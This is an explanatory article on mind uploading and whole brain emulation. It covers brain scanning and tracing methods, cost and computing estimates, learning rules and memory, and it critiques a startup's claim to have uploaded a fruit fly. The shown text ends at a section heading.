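# Mind uploading: whether to transfer human minds to software, and whether to do it before or after artificial general intelligence

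## What mind uploading is and what has to be decided

Mind uploading is the transfer of a person's mind to software, usually by copying the brain in detail and running the copy on a computer. Nobody has done it yet. The idea goes back at least to 1929, when the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones without any break in consciousness. For decades it appeared mostly in fiction and philosophy. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on tracing the connections of a whole human brain with electron microscopes, and predicted that a complete analysis was a few decades away. The field still uses the vocabulary of *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap drawn up at Oxford after a workshop with neuroscientists and specialists in scanning and computing.

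### Emulation and simulation

Most proposals for uploading depend on whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain's internal causes and effects closely enough to behave as that brain would. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it contrasts with simulation. A weather simulation treats the air as coarse blocks and gets next week's temperature roughly right, but it drifts further from the real weather the further ahead it runs. An emulator for an old games console reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, step by step, so a game plays on a laptop as it did on the console, even in levels the emulator's programmers never tried. The programmers can ignore the currents inside the chip because only the logic affects the game.

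A brain simulation likewise captures some features of a brain without reproducing all the mechanisms that matter. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. Let a system's state at time t be x(t). Its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the inputs, and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F also equals f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is probably too strict for brains, since tiny differences make chaotic systems diverge and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that the model's errors should only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might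 well have done.

A simulation of a brain is easy to mistake for a copy of one. The San Francisco startup Exin connected a living mouse to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for three nights, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*. The AI agent repeatedly chose pictures and sounds, predicted the mouse's reaction, compared the prediction with what happened and updated its model. It did this 2,185 times on the third night. The result, which Exin's founder calls a digital twin, is a simulation, because the agent fitted it to signals from the mouse and did not copy the mouse's circuits. The founder concedes that it still generalises poorly to new stimuli.

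A chatbot trained on someone's diary is a simulation too. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that such a chatbot learns the patterns of the text. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report having none. Recording more of the person's life is unlikely to close this gap, because Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has at least 10¹⁴ connection strengths, spread across 10²² possible connections, while a recording of a whole lifetime's experience would contain fewer than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits.

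A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. The map of the adult fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contact points where one neuron signals to another. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) describes the map as a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how the contact changes when the animal learns. An emulation therefore also needs learning rules, which specify how neurons and their connections change with experience. Without them, a copy might respond like the original at first but never form a new memory.

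### Scan, translate, run

The 2008 roadmap breaks the work into three steps, starting with a scan. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and photograph the pieces in enough detail to trace the thinnest fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less.

The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces each neuron from image to image, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates how each one behaves. The results go into a database, and neuroscientists supply the equations that update it from one moment to the next.

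A computer then runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body in an environment. The body matters because people cut off from sensation and movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, and a human emulation presumably would too.

Sandberg and Bostrom's central assumption is that people can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Good data on the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they affect each other, should be enough. This requires some level of detail, perhaps the synapse or the concentrations of molecules inside it, below which everything can be summarised without changing what the brain does. They accept that if no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

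Zanichelli and colleagues keep most of this scheme but give equal weight to recording living, active brains, because scientists can't tell how neurons fire from their connections alone. A dead brain can't be recorded this way, so to upload from one, scientists would have to learn to infer function from structure by studying animals in which they can measure both. Otherwise, some of the information needed for the upload would be missing.

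### Three routes to an upload

Destructive scanning images a brain by a method that destroys it, such as cutting it into thin slices. Chalmers (2014) reports in *Mind Uploading* that many people expect this method to work first. The record so far supports that expectation, because synaptic connectomes come from dead, sliced tissue.

Non-destructive scanning would leave the original person alive beside the copy, but it faces physical obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom think magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the only non-invasive method that could work even in principle, but the drift of water molecules in living tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, a resolution some 150 times too coarse for the thinnest fibres. Each heartbeat also moves the brain, by a tenth of a millimetre or more in cats. Some authors have proposed sending in a trillion microscopic machines to sit on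 the neurons and record from inside, but nobody can build them or say whether a brain would tolerate them.

Gradual replacement means swapping parts of a living brain for artificial parts, one at a time. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes over its job and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. Many people find this less frightening than slicing, because there is no obvious moment at which the person stops existing. It is also much harder, because the devices would have to read living, changing tissue and connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone with such devices could already scan a brain by taking it apart. They doubt gradual replacement will come first, though it may become the preferred method.

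So the first people with a real choice will probably face the destructive version, in which the scan ends the life of the body.

### Where things stand

No laboratory has uploaded an animal. Startups and hobbyists have put virtual flies on screen this year, but Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, out of more than a million. In the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons estimates that the first human emulation is decades away. AI has moved much faster. It can now run a night of experiments on a mouse, and it has cut key error rates in tracing neurons by a factor of ten or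 more. Schons took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would make advanced AI safer, but the speed of AI has made him less certain of that reason.

The comparison matters because of two other technologies, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can; the term covers engineered systems, not minds copied from brains. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers's *The Singularity* quotes a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good described something close to superintelligence, an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected a rapid chain of improvements to follow.

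### Who has to decide what

A person considering uploading has to decide whether to do it and at what point in life. Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. An upload might be fully conscious but still be a new person with a dead person's memories. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive the process, but he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan.

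For now, the option available to people is brain preservation, which means fixing or cooling a brain so that its structure lasts, in the hope of later revival or uploading. About half a dozen companies preserve brains or whole bodies in the cold, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. One American firm, Nectome, combines chemical fixation with low temperatures. Its procedure cannot keep a brain working or restore its activity, as Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* notes, so customers must hope that others will invent the technology to revive or upload them.

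Doctors and lawmakers have to decide what to permit. The smallest step would be to allow preserving the brain of someone already legally dead. A bigger step would be to let preservation or scanning begin as part of medical aid in dying, in which a terminally ill adult legally receives medication to end their life. The hardest case is a healthy adult who asks for a destructive scan, because one doctor may see the operation as a rescue and another as a killing, and no test available today could settle who is right. When Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked more than 300 American physicians how likely it was that preservation, under the right conditions, could keep enough information for a future revival, the median answer was 25.5%.

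Lawmakers would also have to decide the legal status of an emulated person, meaning the person, or apparent person, that a running human emulation produces. For example, if the original person is still alive, someone would have to rule on which of the two owns the original's house.

Funders and governments choose which technology to push forward, and they could have a large influence on emulation because so few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world do so directly. Funders and governments have less control over whether emulation or AGI comes first, because progress in either can speed up the other. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience. They also saw that partial success in emulation might help AI, for example if researchers learned to run the circuits and learning rules of the cortex as a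 general learning system. That would be neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. A funder who pays for brain research to get emulation first might therefore get AGI sooner instead.

### Three questions about timing

People who ask whether uploading should come "before or after" may have quite different things in mind.

A person who wants to be uploaded has to choose whether to do it before or after a natural death. Destructive scanning before then means giving up whatever life remains, but the brain is in the best possible condition. Waiting avoids that loss, but brain tissue starts to break down soon after blood stops flowing, and people often die where nobody is ready to preserve them.

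No patient or doctor can decide whether uploading arrives before or after AGI, but the order matters to them because AGI would change what uploading is for and how well it works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation while making it easier to achieve.

People also have to decide when to commit to uploading. A healthy forty-year-old loses little by waiting, because the methods may improve, animal experiments will show whether copies work, and the option stays open. Someone with months to live can't wait for that, but the stages of an upload don't have to happen together. Chalmers distinguishes instant uploading, in which the copy starts running as soon as the scan is done, from delayed uploading, in which it starts later. Preserving the brain adds another possible delay, before the scan.

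Whether to upload someone before or after AGI is a separate question from whether to do it before or after they die. Suppose a woman dies next year and has her brain preserved, and a laboratory scans it decades later with tools that AGI helped to design. Her upload would come after both her death and AGI, but she would have to decide now. Her healthy grandson could ask to be scanned the same day, and his upload would come after AGI but before his death. A government could also treat the questions separately. It could try to develop emulation before AGI without permitting anyone to be scanned alive, because scientists could work on the preserved brains of people who had consented and died naturally.

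## Scanning a brain and building a working model of it

Once a laboratory has a chemically preserved human brain and consent to destroy it, the staff still have to turn the brain into a running model. Researchers have done this only for very small animals, and their models leave a lot out.

The largest complete map so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research announced it in *A connectomics milestone* on 3 September 2026. The map contains about 166,000 neurons, compared with 139,255 in the 2024 map of a female fly's brain. A human brain has 86 billion, about 500,000 times as many as the male fly. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one, so every figure for those brains is an extrapolation from small samples.

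### Cutting the brain into pieces

Microscopes and chemicals only work on small pieces of tissue. Laboratories routinely use slabs about a millimetre thick. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that clean cuts get harder as the brain gets bigger. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so staff would have to cut, label and track roughly a million blocks.

For electron microscopy, a diamond knife then shaves each block into sections about 30 nanometres thick, or about 33,000 per millimetre. Technicians can collect the sections on tape or a silicon wafer and image them one by one, or they can photograph the face of the block, remove a thin layer and repeat. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, which gives images that are equally sharp in every direction, but it destroys the tissue it removes. Collected sections give less detail in depth, but technicians can stain them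 again and re-image anything that looks wrong, which is a good reason to keep them when there is only one copy of the brain.

When the cutting goes wrong, neurons on one side of a gap don't line up with those on the other. The best alignment software now gets as few as 0.06% of image pairs wrong. But an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 33,000 sections per millimetre. If that error rate applied to every pair of neighbouring sections, the axon would pass through about 20 bad joins per millimetre, and some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

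### Electrons, light or X-rays

An electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the tissue or bounce off it. Nearly all existing connectomes come from this method, because it easily resolves synapses and the thinnest fibres. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the effective rate at 100 to 200 million once sample changes and downtime are included. The main drawback is that the images show a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it has.

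Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that its fine detail is visible under a light microscope. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel, loosen the bonds that hold it together and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart. One version, LICONN, enlarges tissue about 16 times in each direction and resolves details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. Using a standard laboratory microscope, its developers traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects do. They also attached fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins, so the same images showed both the wiring and some of the chemistry.

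Enlarging a brain 16 times in each direction multiplies its volume by about 4,000. A human brain would become nearly five cubic metres of gel, and nobody has tried expansion on anything like that scale. Some failures would be hard to notice. Uneven swelling would distort the structures in the gel, and if an antibody didn't reach the middle of a block, the receptors there would seem to be missing.

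X-rays can image blocks several millimetres thick without slicing them. SYNAPSE, a group of X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, scanning a whole human brain would take a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, about six times too coarse for the thinnest fibres. Another group has resolved single synapses with X-rays, though only in small samples under special laboratory conditions. X-ray imaging generally leaves the block intact, so a coarse scan might still be a useful guide for putting the pieces back together later.

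The worst imaging failure would be to miss something the model needs and discover this only after the scan, when the brain no longer exists and can't be scanned again. A laboratory should therefore take several animal brains through the whole process, up to a working model, before it scans a person's.

### How long a human scan would take

Zanichelli and colleagues give microscope speeds of 100 million and 200 million voxels a second. If each voxel is a cube 10 nanometres on a side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels and a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. One microscope would need roughly 190,000 years to image the brain at the faster speed and 380,000 years at the slower. An earlier expert estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, falls between the two.

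| Method | Basis for the speed | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | Effective speed of existing machines | 190,000 to 380,000 |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | A measured run: 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours | about 900,000 |
| LICONN's tissue preparation with much faster optics | A projection: nobody has combined them | about 16,000 |

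The comparison is a little unfair to electron microscopy, because LICONN's voxels are about 26 nanometres deep. If the laboratory used 30-nanometre sections and kept the other two voxel dimensions at 10 nanometres, the electron microscopes would need roughly 60,000 to 130,000 years.

The projection of 16,000 microscopes is based on the speed of one called ExA-SPIM, which images expanded tissue at 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as fast as LICONN. Its resolution is currently 250 nanometres or worse, which is far too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could reach the same speed at LICONN's level of detail, the saving would be very large. ExA-SPIM costs between $175,000 and $250,000 to build, so 16,000 machines at that price would cost $3 billion to $4 billion and could finish the scan in a year. Staff, chemicals and each additional round of imaging to look for more proteins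 would cost extra.

Electron microscopes are more expensive. An advanced one costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. Doing 190,000 microscope-years of work in five years would take 38,000 microscopes, at a total cost of between $38 billion and $760 billion.

These calculations may overstate how fast the microscopes can image a brain, because real projects run into delays that a speed rating leaves out. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, leads a project that aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. That is at most one cubic millimetre per microscope per year, while the effective speeds imply three to six. At that pace, imaging a human brain would take 1.2 million microscope-years, though later projects should be faster because part of the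 five years goes on developing the methods.

Compression makes storage less of a problem. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. Software can already compress electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, which companies with large data centres could handle.

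### Tracing neurons and correcting the mistakes

A patient person can trace a neuron by colouring it in from one image to the next. Researchers mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* this way and published the result in 1986. For larger brains, artificial neural networks do the tracing by identifying which voxels belong to the same cell.

The software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two neurons into one. A split often shows up as a fibre that ends for no apparent reason. A merge can produce a cell with two bodies or an impossible shape, but a merge between two thin axons may look normal. Such a merge gives the model connections that the person never had.

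Human proofreaders find and fix these mistakes, and their time has been the biggest cost in electron microscopy projects. In the 2024 fly map, proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron and 33 person-years in total. Mammalian neurons are bigger and more tangled. In the largest mapped piece of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and they had finished only 104 of about 16,000 cells by the original release.

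Proofreading 86 billion neurons at 3.5 hours each would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. At $10 an hour, a rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced work, it would cost $3 trillion. The average time per neuron could turn out quite different, since the 3.5 hours come from the temporal cortex and about 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, but there would still be too much work to do by hand.

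Better software is the most direct way to cut the cost. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that assembles many candidate neurons from fragments and uses a second model to judge which have plausible shapes. It sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality electron microscope images. The same gain on a human brain would reduce proofreading from 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours. Either way, the best published tool would still leave millions of person-years of work, so AI would have to do nearly all of the checking as well. AI has improved fast enough that this seems reasonable to expect.

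Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. In PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins, which serves as its barcode, and antibodies make the combination visible. If a damaged section interrupts a fibre, matching barcodes on either side show that the two pieces belong to the same cell. On about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method.

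Eighteen markers that are each present or absent give 2¹⁸ combinations, about 260,000, which is enough for a small block of tissue but not for a human brain. Twenty-five markers would give 34 million combinations, each shared by a couple of thousand neurons in a human brain. Distance limits the problem, because two neurons with the same barcode usually lie far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would share both a barcode and a synaptic connection, and some of those could be told apart by their positions.

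Delivery is the bigger obstacle. Neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so nobody can add this kind of barcode to an already fixed brain. A living person would need a virus to reach almost every neuron, but a leading candidate reaches 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. For someone who has already died, better software is the more useful investment.

### What the mouse estimates show about cost

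A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to the synapses is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the tracing of just over 1,700 of its axons.

Cost estimates for the whole brain differ widely. Asimov Press reports that a 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion" and for the claim that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total. The higher range fits that share much better, because at the same imaging cost, $1 billion of proofreading would be only about 80% of the total.

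Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, now thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. That estimate is optimistic but not absurd. Cutting the proofreading cost of $7 billion to $21 billion 84-fold would still leave $83 million to $250 million, so the budget works only if the tools improve further or barcodes remove much of the remaining proofreading. The imaging time is also a projection. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need to run continuously for about four years.

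Over the longer term, the cost of a finished neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A funder who wants a human emulation should care more about how much the cost per neuron falls during the mouse project than about whether that project costs $100 million or $1 billion.

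### Giving cells and synapses their properties

To simulate a brain from a finished connectome, modellers need to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strongly, how quickly the effect fades and how readily each neuron fires.

The simplest approach is to use the same values almost everywhere. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the female connectome to build a model of the fly brain with more than 127,000 neurons. They used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. To set the strength of each connection, they multiplied its synapse count by a single number for the whole brain, which they adjusted until activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

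That result is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number, and it is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of the information. But the model has limits that matter for uploading. Its neurons are inactive until the modellers stimulate them, while a real brain is always active. It leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. It can trace a signal from the tongue to a feeding movement, but it can't show what the fly would do if left alone.

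Modellers can get more individual values from the structure itself. In slices of mouse cortex, researchers measured the strength of synapses and then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. Bigger synapses were reliably stronger. If this holds across the brain, modellers could estimate each synapse's strength from its size in the scan. For other properties, they could identify each neuron's type and use values measured in similar cells.

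A more expensive option is to look for the molecules directly. Researchers have used repeated rounds of antibody staining to show more than 20 proteins in one expanded piece of mouse brain. The LICONN team also trained a model to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural images alone, which could make a few of those rounds unnecessary.

The most direct option would be to record the living brain and adjust the model until it reproduces the recording. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain, but too slowly to catch every signal. Nobody can do anything similar in a person. Even if a model matched the recording, it might still behave differently from the brain in a new situation, because very different sets of parameter values can produce the same activity.

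The most promising plan is therefore to infer function from structure, and scientists have begun to collect the animal data. One team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, nearly its whole brain, and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. With enough paired recordings and images, a model could learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure. The Allen Institute expects human emulation to depend on this kind of inference however much computing power is available. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from fish and flies will apply to human brains.

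Mistakes at this stage are harder to notice than a torn section. Badly wrong parameter values are obvious because the simulated neurons may stop firing or fire uncontrollably. But a model with slightly wrong values may pass simple tests and still behave unlike the person.

### Why the wiring may not be enough

The worm is the best reason for caution. Its connectome has been available for four decades, and a home computer could easily hold a model of its neurons, yet no one has faithfully emulated it. One of the most advanced attempts, a 2024 model called BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. Its developers could check only five of them against electrical recordings, and the simulated worm performs one kind of behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

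Neurons also communicate outside the wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to other cells and act for much longer than an ordinary synaptic signal. In flies, they help control feeding, aggression and sleep. Studies have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, and researchers have sensors for only a few. A connectome doesn't show where these molecules go or which cells respond to them.

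The state of a neuron also includes things that ordinary electron microscopy doesn't capture. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation (chemical tags that switch proteins on and off). The exact ion concentrations in a scanned brain probably don't matter for an upload, because they change from moment to moment and a model could start from typical values. Receptor densities are more worrying, because they help determine how strong a synapse is.

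Scientists can find out which details of a brain matter by building models of small animals' brains with and without those details. This work is cheap compared with a human scan and should come first, because it determines what the scan has to record. If synapse size is enough, scientists can use electron microscopy. If the model must include the receptors at each synapse, they will need expansion microscopy or a similar method.

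### Learning rules

An emulation's learning rules have to reproduce both brief and lasting changes. A synapse that has just been active may respond more weakly for a second or so because it has used up its supply of transmitter, and standard models handle this well. Learning and memory depend on changes that last for hours, days or years.

One common rule for lasting changes depends on the timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger. If it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. With Δt as the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, a simple version is:

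Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when it is negative.

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the spikes have to be, usually within tens of milliseconds. The rule is easy to compute, but it doesn't explain what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts or at different rates. More detailed models track the calcium that flows into the synapse. Rules of this kind can also strengthen synapses without limit, because a stronger synapse is more likely to be strengthened again, so modellers have to add something that keeps the model stable.

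Over days, neurons grow new connections and drop old ones. This depends on gene activity and the production of new proteins, and is also affected by sleep, stress and drugs. The rules governing these changes are hard to measure because the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so a scientist can't scan the same brain twice to see what it learned. Laboratories can follow a few synapses in a dish or in a small area of a living brain, but the results may not apply to a whole brain under normal conditions.

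An emulation without these rules would form no new memories, and Zanichelli and colleagues say this applies to both of their main computing scenarios. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be harder to judge. People who take benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, can hold a conversation and later be unable to remember it, so a fairly small chemical change can damage learning without making someone incoherent. An upload with a similar fault could seem fine on its first day but have changed a great deal after a year.

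If the rules are much the same in everyone, scientists will only have to discover them once, and each new upload will need only a scan of that person's brain. But genes influence learning, so some of the rules may have to be fitted to each person.

### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

Whether someone can be uploaded from a fixed brain depends on whether their memories survive in its structure. *What are memories made of?*, by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, examines how far neuroscientists agree about this. Since experimenters learned to switch memories on and off in animals with light, some scientists have said there is a consensus that ensembles of synaptic connections store memories.

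A 2025 survey had 312 respondents, some memory specialists and others general neuroscientists. According to Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead*, most of them think memory has a physical basis, but they agree little on what it is. On average, they gave a 40% probability that people will one day be able to emulate a human brain.

Forty percent is high for an idea many people regard as science fiction. It also reflects opinions about an experiment nobody has done, and the respondents disagree about what that experiment would have to measure. One of the three authors, Emil Kendziorra, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation, though that doesn't change the respondents' answers.

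For someone planning a scan, the disagreement matters more than the average. If memories are stored in which neurons connect and how strongly, a good connectome that includes synapse sizes may capture most of them. If they also depend on the chemical state of each synapse, a scan that records only shapes could produce a model with accurate anatomy but wrong memories.

An animal experiment could settle part of this. Scientists would train an animal and map its brain, and someone who didn't know what the animal had learned would try to work it out from the map. Middlebrooks, in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, asked five experts to discuss how someone might decode a "nontrivial" memory this way. Success would be much stronger evidence than any survey, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the memory might be in the map in a form nobody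 can read yet.

### Running the model

The computing bill depends on how much detail each neuron needs. A very simple neuron model, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, has one equation:

τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R I(t).

The neuron's voltage u rises with the incoming current I and leaks back towards its resting value u₀. R is the cell membrane's resistance, and τ sets the speed of the leak. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. A computer can run this model with as few as 4 operations per millisecond, but the model leaves out the neuron's branches, which also do some computing.

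Zanichelli and colleagues' more detailed scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, with equations for the channels that let ions in and out, and includes the brief changes in synapses. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. With about 170 trillion synapses and 8 operations for each one per update, simulating the synapses takes 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8, or nearly 1.4 × 10¹⁹, operations a second. Simulating the neurons adds about 2%.

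Simulating one person's brain in real time would take about nine million of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, mainly because of the limit on how fast each chip can read its memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, the chips would have to read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes every second, and each H100 can read about 3 × 10¹². The arithmetic alone would take roughly 200,000 chips, each doing about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second. At the H100's theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, 14,000 chips could do that arithmetic, but the chip reaches that speed only on the dense grids of numbers that AI models use. Brain wiring is sparse and irregular, so the chip's slower general-purpose circuits would have to do most of the calculation.

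Neurons in the human cortex typically fire a few times a second or less, so nearly all of those 10,000 updates change nothing important. In practice, anyone running the model would use an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computation by several orders of magnitude even in the detailed scenario, but that looks too optimistic. The program still has to update the neurons at every step, which by their own figures takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the saving can't be much more than fortyfold.

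After that saving, memory becomes the limit. The synapses take up about 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulated person would need about 34,000 H100s. With newer chips that hold 288 gigabytes, the number falls to about 9,400. Learning rules would require more memory, and so more chips, because each synapse would need to keep some record of its recent activity.

So a reasonable estimate for simulating one person at normal speed is tens of thousands of today's chips, if this level of detail is enough. xAI's Colossus data centre opened with 100,000 H100s, so the hardware exists. The software is less mature, and sending spikes between that many chips could slow the simulation down.

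In the largest attempt so far, in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The researchers estimated the wiring from brain scans of one of the team and used about 600 synapses per neuron, several times fewer than a real brain has. The simulation was a useful test of the computers, but it could not have had that person's memories.

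The estimate would change enormously if an emulation needed more detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures: 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model with detailed electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ for one that also follows the cell's chemistry. At 10²², emulating one person would take about 150 million H100s, even if their general-purpose circuits were used perfectly.

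People discussing the brain's computing power sometimes cite a much lower number, 10¹⁵. It comes from an investigation for Open Philanthropy, which found it more likely than not that this would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. A machine built only to do a person's work can use any method that gets the right answers, but copying a particular person requires reproducing that person's brain, including the inefficient parts, unless scientists can show which of them are safe to leave out.

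## Testing whether an upload has worked

Once a model of a brain is running, someone has to check whether it works as the original did. Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, made the best-known claim of success so far on 8 March 2026, when he announced on X that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The posts got millions of views. Many neuroscientists objected, and their objections help show what a real upload would have to do.

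### How the virtual fly works

The company explained its method two days later, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program runs in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, say, or dust lands on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain.
2. The brain model, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, runs for 15 milliseconds.
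3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that the team picked by hand and turns it into commands. One type of neuron sets the forward speed, two others steer, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Ready-made controllers move the virtual body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model sends only very coarse commands, such as "forward" or "left", and doesn't place any of the six legs. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain down to the nerve cord, which turns them into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so the controllers do this instead. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

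That is a sensible way to build a demonstration, but it makes the video weak evidence about the brain model. The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that works on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body like this could make even random output look like fly behaviour. A three-line script that tells the body to groom if it is dusty, eat if there is sugar and otherwise walk might do as well as the brain model.

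According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the activity in the flickering brain shown beside the fly comes from a separate model of the fly's visual system. Eon Systems concedes that the visual activity is somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

### What Eon trained and what it didn't

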